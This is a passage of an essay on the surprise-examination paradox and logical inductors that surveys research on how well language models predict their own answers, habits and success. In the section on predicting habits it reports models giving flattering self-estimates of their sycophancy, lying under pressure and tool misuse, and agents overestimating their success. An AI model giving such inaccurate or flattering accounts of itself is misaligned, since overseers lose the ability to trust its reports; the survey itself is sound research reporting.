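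"Logical Induction" proves that a program can meet this standard. Each day the program combines the traders into one and looks for prices at which that combined trader can gain almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided the traders react continuously to prices.

A logical inductor can consider sentences about its own prices. Let S be "on day n, the price of S is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, S would be true and traders would buy it; if the price were clearly above, S would be false and they would sell. *Logical Induction* proves that in a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 80 cents, ending up so close that no fast trader can tell on which side it will fall. The proportion of true sentences in the series also keeps returning to values near 80 per cent.

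As discussed earlier, a person who always knows exactly how confident he is can find no stable level of confidence in such a claim. A logical inductor can settle on one because its estimates of its own prices are only approximate, though the error shrinks over time.

The inductor also obeys a version of Reflection. Its price for a sentence today approaches the price it expects to post on a given later day. As the insane reasoner showed, that is not yet trust, so a further theorem is needed. Let 1(S) be 1 if S is true and 0 if it is false. Let I be 0 if the later price of S is at most p, 1 if it is above p by more than a small margin, and something in between if it is only slightly above p. If E is the reasoner's present expectation, then

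E(1(S) · I) ≳ p · E(I).

The sign ≳ means that when we apply the theorem to a series of sentences, any amount by which the left side falls short of the right disappears in the long run. Roughly, a logical inductor's probability for S, given that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident of S, is at least 95 per cent, even if its current probability for S is low.

The margin is needed because exact trust would be a mistake. Let S be the sentence "my later price for S will be below 50 cents". If the inductor supposes that the later price is exactly 50 cents, then S is false and it gives S a probability near 0, but if it supposes only that the price is very close to 50 cents, it gives S a probability of roughly one half. It can therefore do better than its later self on a paradoxical sentence when given the exact later price.

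Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust, because the inductor never has to prove that its conclusions are true. If its axioms are consistent, it comes to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that they yield no contradiction in proofs up to any length it can compute. But the probability it assigns to the general claim that they are consistent stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit.

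These guarantees imply little about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence may be very slow, that their algorithm wastes computing power, and that it does not make decisions. According to Demski and colleagues, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

### The inductor as the student

We can apply these theorems, though they are not about examinations, to a teacher who holds an exam every week. A program chooses the day, so the day of each week's exam is a mathematical fact. An exam counts as a surprise if the price of "the exam is tomorrow" was below 80 cents the day before.

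Paradox resistance applies to the teacher who scans the student's brain. Suppose she gives an exam exactly when the scan shows that the student's price for "there is an exam tomorrow" is below 80 cents. That sentence then behaves like the sentence about its own price, so its price approaches 80 cents.

Suppose instead that a rule guarantees one exam each week, on one of two days, and that the teacher promises a surprise every time. The next steps are an inference from the theory that neither paper proves.

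1. After enough weeks, the inductor will price day 2 near $1 whenever day 1 has passed without an exam. An exam on day 2 will then be no surprise.
2. If the teacher kept her promise in every later week, the exam would always be on day 1.
3. This is a pattern that even a very simple program can write down, so the price of day 1 would also approach $1. Those exams would be no surprise either.

Both eliminations succeed, but they show only that the teacher must break her promise infinitely often, not that she will break it this week. A theorem about sequences that look random implies that if she gives the exam on day 1 in 79 per cent of weeks, and no fast method can predict which ones, the price of day 1 approaches 79 cents. In the long run, she then surprises the inductor in 79 weeks out of 100.

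Once the inductor has learned to trust itself, it can also use that trust in a single week with a promised exam. If it supposes that on Tuesday evening it will be confident that the exam won't be on Friday, it can be about as confident of that now. But the student also assumes that he will still accept the announcement on Tuesday evening, and no theorem about self-trust proves that he will.

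## How well language models predict their own answers

The theorems about logical inductors describe how well an ideal reasoner predicts itself in the long run. No such theorem covers language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but we can ask a model to predict its answer and then check the prediction against the answer it gives.

The student needs this ability when he says on Sunday what he will have concluded by Tuesday or Thursday evening. A model can recite the elimination argument from its training text without predicting anything about itself. Predicting an answer is harder when the forecast changes that answer, because the forecast has to account for its own effect. Nearly all experiments so far have not tested this harder case.

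### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a four-step method to test whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks.

1. Record how a model, M1, answers a large set of prompts.
2. Train M1 further on this record, so that it answers questions about what it would do. For example, would its answer to a given prompt favour the short-term or the long-term option?
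3. Train a different model, M2, on the same record to answer the same questions about M1.
4. Ask both models about new prompts.

In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, M1 predicted its own answers better than M2 did. If M1 had only the record to go on, M2 should have done equally well. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about half the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly about a third of the time. Binder and colleagues then trained M1 to behave differently, and its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, although they had not trained it to predict that behaviour. They had no success with longer answers, or with predicting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

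*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections. The models showed strong signs of introspection only after special training, so ordinary models may lack the ability. M1 and M2 may also have learned from different text or may generalise differently, which could explain M1's advantage without introspection.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) answer the objection about training. They gave ten models 796 questions without training them for the task or letting them write out any reasoning before predicting. In one task, each model had to predict the word at a given position within the first ten words of its answer to a prompt. Llama 3.3 70B was right 60 per cent of the time and the weakest model 38 per cent. Across all the tasks, models tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference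 that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

The other objection is harder to answer, because any two models differ in many ways. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* therefore compares each model with others very like it. It measures 21 open models' knowledge of grammar both by the probability each model gives to a sentence and by its answer when asked about the sentence. If the answers came from introspection, they should match the model's own probabilities better than a similar model's. The paper found no evidence that they do.

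*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position on the earlier results, including Binder and colleagues'. On this view, a model predicts its own answers better than other models can because it has access to the abstractions it has learned, but it need not be aware of how it processes a prompt. The dispute does not affect the student, who needs only correct forecasts, however he arrives at them.

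Another of Naphade and colleagues' tasks is closest to his situation. They collected 196 moral dilemmas with two options each and had a model reason about each one ten times to see how often it chose each option. They also asked it to predict, without any written reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning. As a comparison, they had it choose immediately. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. It could therefore predict its conclusions fairly accurately before writing out the reasoning.

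This does not show that the model was predicting itself. When Naphade and colleagues looked inside a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a forecast spread its attention over more of the dilemma, and they conjecture that this makes its analysis more careful. If so, the model may have reached the reasoned conclusion early instead of forecasting it. That would still help the student, who also goes through the reasoning on Sunday to find out what he will conclude on Tuesday. But then asking the model what any careful reasoner would choose should produce equally accurate answers, and the experiment did not include that question.

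### Predicting a habit

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did include such questions in *Strangers to Themselves*, which studied habits instead of single answers. They measured how often models behaved in certain ways across nine sets of tests, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They then asked the models to predict these rates. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

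| Prediction of a model's behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own, after seeing its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its own, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

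More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions with the behaviour of every model and found a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the others'. A model's predictions added a little to what one could infer from the measured behaviour of other models, so they may contain some self-knowledge, but they mostly reflected a general picture of how AI assistants behave.

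The models' predictions about themselves were also flattering. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0 per cent for every subject when asked how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected. On the tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. Larger models were not clearly better. On the four tests suitable for the comparison, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had correlations from a description alone that were only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, though the margin of error was wide enough to allow for a modest improvement.

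These results are consistent with the more favourable ones, because a model's habits are harder to predict than its next answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that while a model processes a prompt, its computation may already contain some properties of the answer, but no single computation contains its average behaviour over hundreds of prompts. This hypothesis would explain why training a model to predict single answers did not help it predict rates.

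The student has to make both kinds of prediction. He has to predict what he will deduce on Tuesday from given premises, which is a single answer, and the evidence that models can predict such answers is moderately encouraging. He also has to predict whether he will still believe his teacher after several days without an exam. That depends more on his habits of trust, and a model in his place would probably predict it badly.

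### Predicting success

A person who gives a model a task may also want to know in advance whether it will succeed. To answer, the model has to forecast its own performance, which also depends on the difficulty of the task. Studies that ask for such forecasts consistently find that models predict success far more often than they achieve it.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they could not. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

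The error was still large in October 2026. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a computer terminal task and estimated their chance of success before taking any action. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set of tasks, the errors rose to 15, 24 and 41 points because the models' success rates fell more than their forecasts did.

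In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 difficult software repairs to test whether the forecasts improve once the work is under way. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the repairs, estimated the chance of success at several stages. The table gives the average estimates and the actual success rates in per cent.

| | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished repair | Actual success |
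|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 27 |

Before the work began, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 99 per cent. The models' estimates fell during the attempt, and Claude Opus 4.5's ended up too low. The drop was of little use, because it was about the same for repairs that would work as for those that would fail. When the second agent saw only the finished repair, its estimates were high again.

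The estimates made before the attempt were slightly better at separating successes from failures than those made afterwards. When a successful repair was compared with a failed one, GPT-5.2-Codex's earlier estimate was higher for the successful repair 62 per cent of the time and its later estimate 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With only 100 tasks, the difference between the two could be due to chance. Telling the agent to look for bugs before it judged a finished repair reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 points.

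Barkan and colleagues had found a different pattern when they asked ten models for a new forecast after every action on 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, so the studies don't establish whether a model's confidence generally rises or falls during a task. The reasoning models that Barkan and colleagues tested were no better at forecasting than the others.

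Poor forecasts also led the models to make bad decisions. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each model could solve half the tasks, so it would break even by accepting them all, while a perfect forecaster would make 50 cents per contract on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. Even after several failures, every model expected to succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and began to make a profit, mainly because it became more cautious. It did not get better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing.

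A student with this fault would be too sure on Sunday that he will work out the day by Thursday. The elimination argument depends on this kind of confidence, though none of these experiments had a model predict what it would deduce about its own knowledge.

### Models and the puzzle itself

There seems to be no systematic test of language models on the surprise examination. The closest is a single prompt in *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a pseudonymous collection of well-known puzzles changed so that the familiar solution no longer fits. In its version of the unexpected hanging, the executioner tells the prisoner on Monday which day he will die, and the hanging takes place on Friday. The model has to say whether the execution was a surprise.

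By the ordinary definition it was not a surprise, because on Thursday evening the prisoner already knew the day. The collection's author reports "Confusing answers by all LLMs" but gives no scores for this prompt, and admits that the question is open to interpretation. One could say, for instance, that the surprise came on Monday. The remark dates from no later than January 2025, and the author notes that models had been steadily improving at such puzzles, especially once they began to reason before answering.

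*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on 149 variations of 25 familiar logic puzzles and found that they often confidently gave the remembered solution when it no longer applied. A correct account of the surprise examination is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about it. Even a correct answer to an altered version would be evidence only that the model can reason about a prisoner, not that it can predict its own conclusions.

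### Forecasts that change the answer

Blandfort and Pawar encountered a similar problem when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. A developer could measure the new behaviour and retrain the model, but each round might change the behaviour again, just as each corrected public forecast can provoke a new reaction.

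Here, however, the change comes from the training and not from any particular forecast. In the experiment with contracts, a forecast of failure may lead the model to decline the contract. But the forecast is about whether the model could do the task, and declining does not change whether it could.

No published experiment seems to have shown a model its own forecast before it answers and then checked whether the forecast was still correct, though such a test would be easy to design. Suppose a model chooses option A in 70 per cent of runs when it sees no forecast. In further runs, we tell it that its chance of choosing A is 0 per cent, 10 per cent and so on up to 100, and record how often it chooses A in each case. This shows which forecasts, if any, are correct once the model has read them. We then ask the model, in a fresh run, to name such a forecast. If the only correct one is 55 per cent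 and the model says 70, it has predicted how often it chooses A without a forecast but has not allowed for the effect of reading one.
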